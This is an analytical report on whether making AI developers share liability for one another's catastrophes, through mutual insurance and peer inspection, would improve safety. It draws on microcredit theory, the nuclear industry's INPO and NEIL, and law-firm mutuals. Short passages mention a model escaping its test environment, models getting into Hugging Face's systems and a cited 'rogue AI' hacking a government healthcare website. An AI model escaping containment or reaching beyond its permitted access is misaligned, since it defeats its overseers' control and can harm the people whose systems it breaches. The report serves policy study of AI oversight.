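A company that must help pay for a competitor's catastrophe gains when that catastrophe becomes less likely. Its yearly gain from monitoring is its share of the excess loss (the damage that the responsible developer does not pay for) times the fall in the yearly probability of that loss:

gain = share × excess loss × fall in probability

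In the earlier example of a $60 billion catastrophe, the responsible developer, E, pays $25 billion, and its peers A, B, C and D owe the other $35 billion in proportion to their revenue. If monitoring E would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.5% to 0.4%, the four peers' combined expected losses would fall by $35 million a year. A, which would owe 40% of the peers' share, would save $14 million of that, and D would save $3.5 million.

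If the monitoring costs $20 million a year, no peer will pay for it alone, although the four together would gain $15 million after paying for it. All of them gain if they split the cost in the same proportions as the bill, with A paying $8 million and D paying $2 million. If they split it equally, D pays $5 million for a benefit of $3.5 million and has reason to refuse.

Free-riding is less of a problem among four companies than in a large industry. A and B would gain $24.5 million between them, so they could pay for the monitoring without C and D, but each would rather benefit without paying. With a hundred equal peers, each would gain only $350,000, and 58 of them would have to contribute to cover the cost.

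This result depends on the numbers assumed. If monitoring cut the probability by 0.15 percentage points, A would gain $21 million and would monitor E without the other peers' help. But if the law capped each peer's bill at $2 billion, each would gain only $2 million from the original reduction. The four together would then gain $8 million, less than the $20 million cost of monitoring.

### Why the peers would need a common monitor

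Monitoring E makes it safer only if E changes what it does. Suppose reducing the risk requires a safeguard that would cost E $30 million a year. The safeguard and the monitoring together cost $50 million and prevent $60 million of expected damage. But E skips the safeguard because its own expected payments would fall by only $25 million. Its peers could offer to pay the $5 million difference, or an insurer could charge E an extra $6 million a year until it adopted the safeguard.

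A competitor normally has no right to inspect E's systems or fine E, but a mutual could obtain both powers by making them conditions of cover. A mutual would also avoid duplicate inspections. If each of five developers sent inspectors to the other four, the 20 inspections would cost $400 million a year at $20 million each. A single inspectorate could examine all five for $100 million.

The inspectors' findings could also affect how much each developer owed for the others' disasters. In the earlier table of charges, D owed $10.5 billion under the charge by risk because its safeguards were poor. If D improved them enough to earn an ordinary rating, its bill would fall to about $4.4 billion. At a 0.5% yearly chance of such a bill, D would save about $31 million a year on average, whether or not its rivals put any pressure on it. Friedman's formula would not produce this saving because it is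 based on size.

Trout doubts that the prospect of a bill after a disaster would be enough to make developers organise themselves, partly because of how nuclear operators behaved before Three Mile Island. In a mutual, members would pay in advance and elect the board. Trout calls this the closest feasible arrangement to letting competitors vote on each other's behaviour.

A vote might be useful even if every developer cared only about the public. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 23%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A mutual could reduce this risk by requiring a second opinion, but only if it could stop a release or make it very expensive.

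### What happens to the firm's own care

The threshold at which peers start to pay determines how the benefit of a safer E is divided. The table shows how much a fall of 0.1 percentage points in E's risk is worth to each developer per year, first with an exhaustion threshold and then with peers paying for all damage above $10 billion.

| Developer | Peers pay above $25 billion | Peers pay above $10 billion |
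|---|---|---|
| E | $25 million | $10 million |
| A | $14 million | $20 million |
| B | $10.5 million | $15 million |
| C | $7 million | $10 million |
| D | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| All five | $60 million | $60 million |

The lower threshold moves $15 million of the benefit from E to its peers without changing the total. Friedman calls this kind of moral hazard a feature rather than a bug because it gives the peers more reason to restrain E. The peers' gain rises from $35 million to $50 million, and A's reaches $20 million, so A would break even if it paid for all the monitoring itself.

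However, E now has less reason to take care on its own initiative. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year. With the exhaustion threshold, E buys it because it saves E $25 million. With the lower threshold, E saves only $10 million and doesn't buy it. Its peers must then spend $20 million on monitoring and make up the $10 million difference between the safeguard's cost and E's savings. If they succeed, the industry has spent $40 million on a safeguard that E would otherwise have bought for $20 million.

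The lower threshold does not make more expensive safeguards worthwhile either. Monitoring costs $20 million and the benefit to all five is $60 million, so monitoring E can make them better off as a group only if the safeguard costs less than $40 million, wherever the threshold is.

Friedman's argument works much better for existing moral hazard, because the potential victims who now bear it cannot inspect E. Lowering the threshold creates new moral hazard, and the extra monitoring can at best restore the care that E would have taken had the threshold stayed where it was.

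### Theories of mutuals

Economists have several explanations for why mutuals exist, and most do not depend on members monitoring one another. Henry Hansmann's 1985 article *The Organization of Insurance Companies* is a main source for Trout's point that customer ownership reduces conflict between an insurer and its customers. That point assumes that members have similar interests and can control the managers they hire. Frontier developers all want cheap cover, but they also compete to put one another out of business.

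In *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, Smith and Stutzer (1995) conclude that mutuals arose to deal with moral hazard and aggregate uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the pool's total losses rather than about which members will suffer them. They argue that unequal information explains mutuals' contracts better than conflicts between owners, managers and customers do.

*Adverse Selection, Aggregate Uncertainty, and the Role for Mutual Insurance Contracts* (1990) assumes that customers know their own risk better than insurers do and that insurers cannot diversify away all the risk they take on. Some customers then choose a mutual's policy, under which they share the insurer's gains and losses, while others choose an ordinary policy, and this choice helps sort them by risk. Frontier AI developers also face aggregate uncertainty, since nobody knows how often catastrophes will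 happen. But compulsory membership in a mutual would remove the choice that sorts them, and even if membership were voluntary, a developer that was wrongly confident in its own safety might be happy to join.

A mutual can also encourage care through its deductible. Von Bieberstein, Feess and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard, Risk Sharing, and the Optimal Pool Size*, model a pool of identical members who cannot see how careful the others are. Each member pays a fraction *r* of its own loss directly, and all *n* members, including the one that had the loss, split the rest equally. The member's effective share of its own loss is therefore:

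effective share = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

With five members and a direct share of 25%, each member effectively bears 40% of its own loss. With a hundred members, the figure falls to about 26%, and the pool would have to raise the direct share to about 39% to restore the 40%. Von Bieberstein and colleagues find that members are always better off in a larger pool if it makes this kind of adjustment, because they gain more from spreading the risk more widely than they lose from the higher direct share.

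This suggests that a pool can control moral hazard without any monitoring, but the model assumes that losses are independent and that no loss exceeds a member's wealth. E has $25 billion and could cause $60 billion of damage, so no contract can make it bear more than about 42% of the loss. The exhaustion threshold already makes E bear that much, so any further care has to come from rules, inspections or pressure from others.

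### Theories of joint liability

The economic theory closest to Friedman's argument concerns small loans to farmers. In Stiglitz (1990), *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, a borrower chooses between a safe project and a risky one that earns more if it succeeds but less on average. A borrower whose project fails repays nothing, just as a judgment-proof developer does not pay for all the damage it causes. Large loans make the risky project more tempting, so the bank limits how much it lends.

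The bank then asks a neighbour to cosign the loan. If the borrower defaults, the neighbour must pay a set fraction of the loan, unless the neighbour has defaulted too. Stiglitz shows that this lets the bank lend more while both borrowers still prefer the safe project. He also shows that the borrowers are better off, even though they bear some of each other's risk.

Stiglitz assumes two identical borrowers whose projects succeed or fail independently. He also assumes that they choose their projects together and learn about each other at no cost because they live side by side. Developers have to spend heavily to learn what their rivals are doing. The proof also covers only small payments by the cosigner, and A's $14 billion bill would not be small.

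The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh inspired the model. It lent an average of about $70 to members of groups of around five, who were responsible for one another's debts and could not borrow again until the group had repaid. Stiglitz reports a default rate of about 2%, compared with 60% to 70% at some other lenders, and attributes much of the success to peer monitoring. He warns that members of large groups would leave the monitoring to others and avoid the ill will of reporting a neighbour. There are about as many frontier developers as there were farmers in a Grameen group, which is encouraging. But the farmers chose their partners, so careful borrowers could avoid reckless ones, and developers in a compulsory scheme would not have that choice.

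*Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991), which Stiglitz wrote with Richard Arnott, relaxes some of these assumptions. It considers people who have ordinary insurance and also help one another after a loss. This help is beneficial if they can observe one another's precautions perfectly, but harmful if they know no more about them than the insurer does, because it then weakens their reason to be careful and displaces better insurance. Friedman's claim that moral hazard is useful therefore depends on how well developers can observe their rivals' precautions.

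In Conning's model in *Monitoring by Peers or by Delegates?*, monitoring takes resources and borrowers need not know more than outsiders. Joint liability can still be worthwhile, because a stake in each other's projects motivates borrowers in a way that an outside monitor cannot replicate. Che, in *Joint Liability and Peer Monitoring under Group Lending*, finds that free-riding usually makes group loans unattractive if the group borrows only once. They can become attractive if the projects repeat indefinitely, because members can then credibly threaten to punish one another. A catastrophe might happen only once, so a bill sent afterwards gives developers little opportunity to build this discipline. A mutual that inspected its members and adjusted their premiums every year would give them more opportunity to do so.

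The evidence from actual lending is mixed. *Moral Hazard, Peer Monitoring, and Microcredit* (2010) describes a study in Paraguay that experimentally measured how inclined borrowers were to monitor one another, then followed their real loans for six months. Borrowers in groups with above-median monitoring were 36% less likely to have trouble repaying. But people who are inclined to monitor may differ in other ways, so monitoring may not have caused all of the reduction.

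A Philippine bank ran a better test of group liability by removing it from randomly selected groups. *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gine and Karlan 2008) reports that defaults had not risen after three years and concludes that banks can monitor and enforce loans as well as peers can. The members had already screened one another when the groups formed, so their knowledge of each other may still have helped. The result suggests that a competent central monitor may matter more than shared liability. However, a mutual may fail to notice that a developer has weakened a safeguard, which is harder to detect than a missed loan payment.

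### What could stop developers from monitoring one another

A developer may know less about a competitor's safeguards than a farmer knows about a neighbour's field. Unreleased models, training methods and internal test results are among the most useful evidence, but they are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. Trout notes that ideas and algorithms spill over to competitors more easily than physical assets do. A mutual could employ its own inspectors and bind them to secrecy, but Trout suggests that developers lend it engineers, which would put competitors' staff close to those secrets.

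Companies can test one another's models without sharing everything. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic did such joint safety testing. Felstead expects this cooperation to give each company a stake in the others' safety, whereas Friedman expects companies to cooperate because they have a financial stake. But testing a model reveals little about how well its developer protects it from theft, or what unreleased models the developer is running internally.

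Near-misses are even easier to hide. Another company was affected when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, but if a model escaped its test environment and stayed within its developer's own network, no outsider might ever know. Felstead proposes that developers tell one another about incidents and near-misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works.

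A mutual would have to make hiding a near-miss more expensive, on average, than reporting it. If reporting one raises a developer's premium by $10 million and the mutual discovers 20% of hidden near-misses, the penalty for hiding one must exceed $50 million. If it discovers only 2%, the penalty must exceed $500 million. The mutual could also charge less for near-misses that members report promptly, though members would still fear lawsuits.

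Even with full access, the inspectors might not be able to tell whether a model was safe. In 2025, Trout described the science of testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities as no more than a year old. If E's inspectors missed half the problems they were supposed to find, the probability would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. The four peers together would then gain $17.5 million, less than the $20 million cost.

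Some competitors might also benefit from the catastrophe. If E collapsed and its customers moved to A, A might earn an extra $20 billion in profit over the following years. That is $6 billion more than its bill, so A would lose money by helping to prevent the catastrophe even if monitoring were free. But Trout warns that a serious accident could cause an "AI winter", a long collapse in investment and demand. If this cost A $10 billion, the catastrophe would leave A $4 billion worse off, and A would again have a financial reason to help prevent it.

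This problem is worse if peers start paying only once E's assets are exhausted, because E is then bankrupt. A lower threshold might keep E in business, leaving A fewer customers to gain. This strengthens Friedman's case for sometimes starting the peers' payments early, even though doing so weakens E's own incentives.

A competitor could also exaggerate E's dangers. If a safety complaint delayed E's next model and earned A an extra $50 million, A would gain far more from the delay than the $14 million it expects from making E safer. E would know this and might dismiss an honest warning as a competitive trick. Felstead's list of possible agreements includes a pause in development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Such an agreement would be especially easy to abuse if rivals decided when the threshold had been crossed. Independent staff could decide instead, using tests that all the members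 agreed to in advance, though the members would still elect the board that appointed those staff.

The reward for winning the race may outweigh all these sums. Suppose the winner can expect $500 billion in profits, and skipping a safeguard raises E's chance of winning by just 0.02 percentage points. That extra chance is worth $100 million to E, more than the $60 million in expected damage that the safeguard would prevent in a year. E would therefore skip the safeguard even if it had to pay for all the damage itself.

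Trout argues that developers' leaders believe the stakes are even higher, and that a start-up is likely to worry more about falling behind its competitors than about a rare catastrophe. Trout cites reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after releasing a model. These reports are evidence of competitive pressure, but they do not show how the same companies would behave if they had to pay for one another's disasters.

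E's advantage from skipping the safeguard comes at its competitors' expense, so all five developers could agree to adopt the safeguard without changing who was likely to win. A mutual could make the safeguard a condition of cover for every member. It would need to enforce the rule with a penalty harsher than a surcharge based on expected losses, such as cancelling the insurance that a developer needed to operate. Even then, a developer outside the mutual could skip the safeguard and gain an advantage over every member.

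## What nuclear operators did after they began sharing losses

American nuclear operators owe retrospective premiums for one another's accidents, jointly own a mutual insurer and inspect one another's plants. Reddy argues that operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which organises the inspections, partly because they realised they could be billed for someone else's negligence. If so, the industry would be the best real example of the peer monitoring that Friedman expects from AI developers. INPO probably made reactors safer, but the dates and the sums involved suggest that the premiums had little to do with its creation.

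### The order of events

*Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) reports that about fourteen operators formed their first mutual in 1973. It insured their plants against damage and gave them an alternative to the pools run by commercial insurers. Two years later, Congress introduced retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor. By 1982 these premiums had fully replaced the government money that had backed the industry since 1957.

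During the 1970s, nuclear operators mostly kept to themselves. Officials remembered each utility then as an "island unto itself", according to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of how the industry changed. The book draws on well over a hundred interviews.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December, the operators founded INPO.

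After the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators also founded a second mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Its early policies helped an owner buy electricity from elsewhere while a damaged reactor was shut. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that the owner of Three Mile Island had arranged to borrow up to $412 million for this purpose. The estimated cost of the clean-up was $1 billion, and the undamaged reactor next door did not restart until October 1985. Dubin and Rothwell estimate that losing a reactor would cost its owner about $100 million a year, even if customers paid most of the cost of replacing its electricity.

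### How INPO inspects its members

INPO evaluates every American nuclear site about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the process in 2011, while considering whether oil companies should copy it. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites. A typical team had about 20 inspectors. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing its report and reviewing it with INPO's president. INPO's annual budget of $99 million came to about $950,000 per reactor.

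INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites had a 1, most of the others had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A plant with a 5 must shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president shows the chief executives one another's grades in a closed meeting, and anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive who described this to Rees as "management by embarrassment".

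Sharing losses seems to hold executives' attention. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them oddly tactful, because chief executives were nervous about what a blunt one might do to them. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive later said discussions had become more candid. INPO still shares lessons with the whole industry but removes the plant's name.

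NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with better INPO grades, which its staff may read at INPO's office but can't copy. A member that left INPO would have to arrange equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling that member's cover. No member had tried this by the time the Deepwater Horizon commission reported. Losing cover would be serious because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires about $1.06 billion of insurance or equivalent protection for cleaning up each site after an accident.

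In June 2026, the rating agency AM Best reported that NEIL insured essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities. NEIL employs its own engineers to help members prevent losses. It can also charge each member a retrospective premium of ten times its annual premium, so a member paying $5 million a year could owe another $50 million. NEIL has never charged a retrospective premium, but it requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral in case it does.

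American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public, rates each reactor on twelve measures, including radiation exposure and the operator's record with regulators. A good rating cuts the premium by up to 20%, and a bad one raises it by up to 30%. The average premium in 1987 was about $800,000, which a rating could lower to $640,000 or raise to $1.04 million. By Dubin and Rothwell's estimate, an owner whose reactor shut down would lose that $400,000 difference in a day and a half. The rating could therefore have only a modest effect on an operator's behaviour, although the insurer's inspectors may have given useful advice.

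### A failing operator brought into line

INPO has no legal power to close a plant or dismiss its managers, but Rees describes how it brought about both at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. They blamed the managers of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for not enforcing standards. A year later, inspectors found serious problems again. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote the company's chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but inspectors still found many faults on their next visit.

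INPO's concerns then prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, INPO convened a panel of industry executives, who condemned it. According to TMIA, a local campaign group, Pate publicly criticized the company's management in January 1988. Trout notes that INPO also took the exceptional step of showing the company's board the warnings that its managers had ignored. The board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

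For about three years, Philadelphia Electric's managers resisted bad reports, repeated inspections and a personal appeal from INPO's president. They lost their jobs only after the government had closed their plant, though Trout and the Deepwater Horizon commission both treat the case as proof of INPO's power. INPO still mattered a great deal, because its experts found the problems and recognized that the recovery plan was inadequate. An AI mutual might do the same for a developer with weak safeguards, but it too would need someone with the power to stop the developer from operating.

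### Safety before and after

Reactors became much more reliable after 1979. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive gave the Deepwater Horizon commission in 2010. In the 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced about 63% of its maximum output. By 2010, the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year and produced about 91%, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six.

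These figures come from the industry, but independent researchers found a similar trend. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by the economist Paul David and two colleagues, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage had been falling at each plant since the plant opened, and fell faster after Three Mile Island. The plants with the worst records before the accident improved the most. INPO's pressure on poor performers could explain this, but so could closer attention from regulators. Some of those plants may also have been unlucky before 1979.

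The lack of another American meltdown is weaker evidence. In 1985, the NRC estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 0.03% a year for each reactor. With 100 reactors, that implied about a 45% chance of at least one meltdown over the next 20 years. Even if safety had not improved, the industry would have had about a 55% chance of avoiding one.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major factor but name several others. Better-run companies took over plants from weaker ones, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. Some state regulators also began rewarding owners for keeping their reactors running.

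### Whether the premiums were responsible

Retrospective premiums had existed for four years when operators founded INPO, but they were too small to justify its cost, even if it had prevented every accident. The NRC's 1985 risk estimate implied about a 3% chance each year of a meltdown at one of 100 reactors. If every meltdown had triggered the full $5 million premium, the expected cost would have been $150,000 a year per reactor. INPO's 2010 budget per reactor was about three times that after adjusting for inflation.

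The premiums may matter more now. By 2005, the maximum premium had risen to $95.8 million per reactor. At the same level of risk, the expected cost would be about $3 million a year, so operators would save money on premiums alone if INPO prevented a third of accidents. Faure and Vanden Borre argue that sharing these costs gives operators a strong incentive to monitor one another. That is a plausible reason for operators to keep INPO going, but it doesn't plausibly explain why they started it.

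Dubin and Rothwell studied how the premiums affect an operator's care over its own reactor. They modelled how soon an operator would install a safety system that the NRC had made compulsory without setting a deadline. The system cost $17 million at first, became cheaper over time and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. In the model, an operator with a maximum premium of $5 million waited 3.8 years. Raising the maximum to $65 million for all operators shortened the wait by less than three months. But if installing the system also cut the operator's $65 million premium by 30%, the operator waited only about 20 months.

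An equal premium has little effect because one operator can hardly change its chance of being billed. Installing the system makes an accident at the operator's own reactor 0.003 percentage points less likely, which saves it an average of about $2,000 a year on a $65 million premium. The discount is worth far more because it applies whichever reactor has the accident. With a 3% chance of a bill each year, 30% off $65 million saves the operator an average of about $585,000 a year.

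The model does not include pressure between operators, so it cannot show whether sharing losses encourages monitoring. Its results suggest that a large bill will not by itself make each company more careful. In the 1980s, Congress considered charging safer reactors less, but the law still charges every reactor equally.

### Fear, regulation and property insurance

Fear for the industry's survival fits the timing much better. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other utility heads that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee", the idea behind the title of Rees's book. Politicians might have closed every reactor after another accident, because coal and gas plants could replace them. Dubin and Rothwell estimated that a closure of just 18 days would have cost an owner as much as the maximum retrospective premium at the time.

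However, this danger also existed before 1979, and operators did little about it until an accident made it obvious. Even afterwards, a common reputation did not always lead to cooperation. European operators had formed their own mutual in 1978, but it grew slowly. Faure and Vanden Borre attribute this partly to a lack of solidarity among them. Some preferred to buy insurance from commercial pools or from NEIL.

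Federal regulation gave INPO much of its force. The Deepwater Horizon commission contrasts INPO's success with American utilities' regulation of their own coal ash storage. The utilities opposed federal rules and followed a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from imposing rules. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Coal ash frightens people less than radiation does, which may partly explain the difference. Still, utilities did not always police themselves well, and at Peach Bottom they had a regulator's help.

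NEIL covers damage to its members' own plants rather than harm to the public, so it gains from preventing a meltdown even if no court holds the operator liable. Such damage can be expensive. At Three Mile Island, the clean-up cost about 14 times as much as the public's claims. An AI catastrophe might leave the developer's property undamaged, for example if terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon. A developers' mutual would therefore have a reason to prevent such attacks only if liability law made its members pay for the harm.

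### What happened when operators began to compete

In the 1980s, most utilities were local monopolies, and regulators set their prices. A utility did not lose customers by lending an engineer to another utility or telling it about a near-miss. It also had little to gain from running a reactor unsafely, because regulators limited its profits. Taylor and Wolak suggest that these conditions partly explain why nuclear operators avoided disaster while banks did not.

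From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Taylor and Wolak warn that these companies may be tempted to keep a reactor running when it should be shut down. Operating a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour. At an ordinary price of $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40,000 an hour above that cost. At $3,000, which prices in Texas reached in the summer of 2011, it earns almost $3 million an hour.

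Safety does not appear to have suffered. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors sold to competing companies with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their reactors better because a safety problem could force a shutdown and cost them large profits. Research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, which Hausman cites, found that the sold reactors' output also rose by about 10 percentage points.

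Later work weakened this result. Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). It is therefore uncertain whether competition made reactors safer, but neither study found that it made them more dangerous.

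This is only mildly encouraging for AI. Nuclear operators all sell the same product, electricity, and fossil-fuel plants usually set its price, so an operator loses almost nothing when another nuclear company improves. An AI developer that shares a better method may lose customers to the company it helped. Hausman also stresses that competing owners had reason to be careful only because a strong regulator could shut an unsafe plant. Owners might skimp on repairs at a plant that was about to close anyway. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, only smaller problems that are probably correlated with it.

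### Secrecy and its critics

INPO's confidentiality may encourage frankness, but it prevents outsiders from judging INPO's work. People who live near a plant with a grade of 4 cannot find out its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO's founders first intended to appoint directors from outside the industry, but they chose utility executives because others argued that the industry would not accept outsiders as legitimate.

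Critics also worried that the government relied too much on INPO. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, takes its title from a complaint by a senior NRC official, who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". INPO meets the NRC four times a year and warns it of serious problems at particular plants, but withholds its full evaluations. An AI mutual could give a regulator its full reports while keeping them from the public and competitors. Developers might then be less open with inspectors, as utilities were when the whole industry could read INPO's reports, but the regulator could check whether the inspectors were too lenient.

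### Which of these conditions AI developers share

The nuclear operators' fear for their industry resembles Trout's warning about an "AI Three Mile Island". Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) also calls AI companies hostages of one another and recommends that they learn from the nuclear industry. It cites a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia as a sign of what could come.

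The comparison between AI developers and nuclear operators is partly right. A disaster could lead to restrictions on every developer, however careful, and the threat of regulation could encourage them to cooperate. But governments would find it harder to do without AI than without nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak point out that banks had less reason than nuclear operators to restrain one another, because the public considers finance essential, so a scandal is unlikely to close the whole industry. The more businesses and governments depend on AI, the more its developers will resemble banks in this respect. Customers can also leave one developer for another after an accident, whereas households in Pennsylvania could not switch to a different nuclear plant.

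There are fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators, so the developers' chief executives could easily meet and compare grades. But having so few members would make anonymity difficult. INPO can hide a plant's identity by removing its name from a report, because the problem might have occurred at any of dozens of sites. With five developers, each would probably recognise the one in the report. Lending inspectors would also put trade secrets at risk, and the Deepwater Horizon commission identified the same obstacle for oil companies.

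The biggest difference is that no American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. INPO also had simple measures, such as the number of emergency shutdowns, which are easy to count and hard to hide. AI has no equally clear sign that a system has come close to causing a disaster.

Nuclear operators began to inspect one another only after an accident prompted them to, and that accident did the public relatively little harm. An accident that prompted AI developers to do the same might do more. Trout's compulsory insurance would start inspections before any accident, provided that lawmakers acted in time.

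## What law-firm mutuals and insurance guaranty funds show

Most nuclear operators were not competing for customers when they began to inspect one another. Large American law firms compete hard for clients, yet about half of the 200 top-earning firms belong to mutuals that cover malpractice claims. Insurers also share losses with their competitors, because when one fails, a state guaranty fund charges the others for its unpaid claims. Unlike law firms, though, insurers in a guaranty fund cannot choose whom they share losses with.

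### How law firms came to insure one another

The fullest account of these mutuals is Baker and Swedloff's *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (2017), which draws on interviews with 53 people, including brokers, underwriters and law firms' own lawyers. Baker and Swedloff started with market leaders and asked them to suggest others. This gave them access to a secretive business, but the sample was not random, and many of the people who praised the mutuals helped to run them.

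Commercial insurers cut back on liability cover in the mid-1970s. Thirty-five law firms responded in 1979 by founding the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS) with $1 million in capital, according to ALAS's *Our Story*. ALAS at first excluded New York firms and charged California firms more. A broker told Baker and Swedloff that this was the policy of ALAS's most important reinsurer. Firms in New York and California therefore set up three smaller mutuals, BAR, MPC and AIM. Some mid-sized firms later formed PilotLegis, which buys insurance for its members as a group but bears no risk itself.

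| Group | Law firms | Lawyers | Losses the members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALAS | 213 | 60,500 | Up to $5 million of a claim |
| PilotLegis | 39 | 1,600 | None |
| BAR | Just under 20 | 12,000 | A minority share of each layer of cover |
| AIM | 13 | 2,600 | About 5% of a $9 million policy |
| MPC | 9 | Over 7,000 | All of the first layer of cover |

These figures come from Baker and Swedloff's research. ALAS has since grown to 224 firms with about 79,000 lawyers, according to its *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company*.

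### Admission, inspection and advice

ALAS accepts only firms with at least 35 lawyers. Before admitting a firm, it reviews the firm's management, past claims and approach to preventing losses. Each member makes one of its partners responsible for loss prevention. ALAS also employs former law-firm partners as advisers whom members can call with difficult questions, such as whether taking on a client would create a conflict of interest. If a member does not meet its requirements, ALAS can take remedial action.

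MPC inspects its members more closely than the others do. Its representatives visit each firm every year, and one outsider said they may stop a lawyer in the hallway to ask whether he or she has read the firm's manual. Some groups also show members one another's claims at meetings. An interviewee said lawyers hated seeing their firm's claims on the board, and some went home and told their partners to do better. The chief executives of nuclear companies feel similar pressure when they see one another's INPO grades.

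MPC has the fewest members, and they bear all of the first layer of cover. Its close inspections therefore fit the theory that companies monitor one another more when each has a larger stake and fewer others to rely on. But PilotLegis members also undergo audits, although they do not share losses, presumably because a good record gets the group better terms from insurers. Competitors may therefore agree to inspections to get cheaper or more reliable insurance, without having to pay for one another's mistakes.

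Insurers that are not mutuals can also influence lawyers. Cohen (1997), in *Legal Malpractice Insurance and Loss Prevention*, argued that malpractice insurers in general were increasingly regulating lawyers' behaviour and might be starting to replace law firms and bar associations as their regulators. Cohen left open whether this was desirable, since that depended on how well insurers regulated lawyers and what the alternatives were.

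The mutuals also seem to have changed what other insurers offer. The broker Aon created a loss-prevention unit to compete with ALAS, and some commercial insurers help pay for outside advisers. Baker and Swedloff conclude that the mutuals probably benefit firms that never join, though they acknowledge that interviews cannot prove it. An AI mutual would have less of this effect at first, because few commercial insurers would compete with it.

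### What rivals tell one another

Members of these mutuals learn a lot about one another's finances, management, growth plans and possible malpractice liability. An executive at a commercial insurer said that MPC could ask questions that no firm would answer for an outside underwriter. This supports Trout's claim that developers would conceal less from a mutual. However, the executive thought such questions were easy to ask in a group of ten people who all belonged to the same club. Some of these lawyers have known one another for decades. AI developers' staff may know one another too, but their companies have less history of keeping one another's secrets.

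A law firm that learns of a rival's growth plans still has to win over that rival's clients and lawyers, whereas a developer might quickly copy a rival's training method.

The mutuals are much less open with outsiders. BAR, MPC and AIM do not publish annual reports. ALAS does, because it has so many members that its totals don't expose any one firm. A mutual of five developers, like MPC, would have difficulty publishing totals without exposing individual members, so the public might never learn whether its inspections worked.

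### Whether claims fell

The best public figures are in *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers' Professional Liability* (Baker and Swedloff, 2015), which draws on ALAS's annual reports. Claims that ALAS did not initially classify as meritless fell by about a third, from 11.4 per 1,000 lawyers in 1991 to 7.5 in 2013. But 1991 was the peak, so measuring from that year exaggerates the long-term improvement. Baker and Swedloff could not tell whether the decline came from better risk management, higher professional standards, the difficulty of suing lawyers or something else.

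An executive at a competing commercial insurer said that ALAS's losses were no better or worse than the rest of the market's, but gave no figures. If this is true, it is discouraging, because ALAS selects careful firms and should have lower losses even if its advice has no effect. The executive who described MPC's questions said its results had been "unbelievably good" and that its members credited peer review. MPC also selects its members, and it has published no figures to check this claim against.

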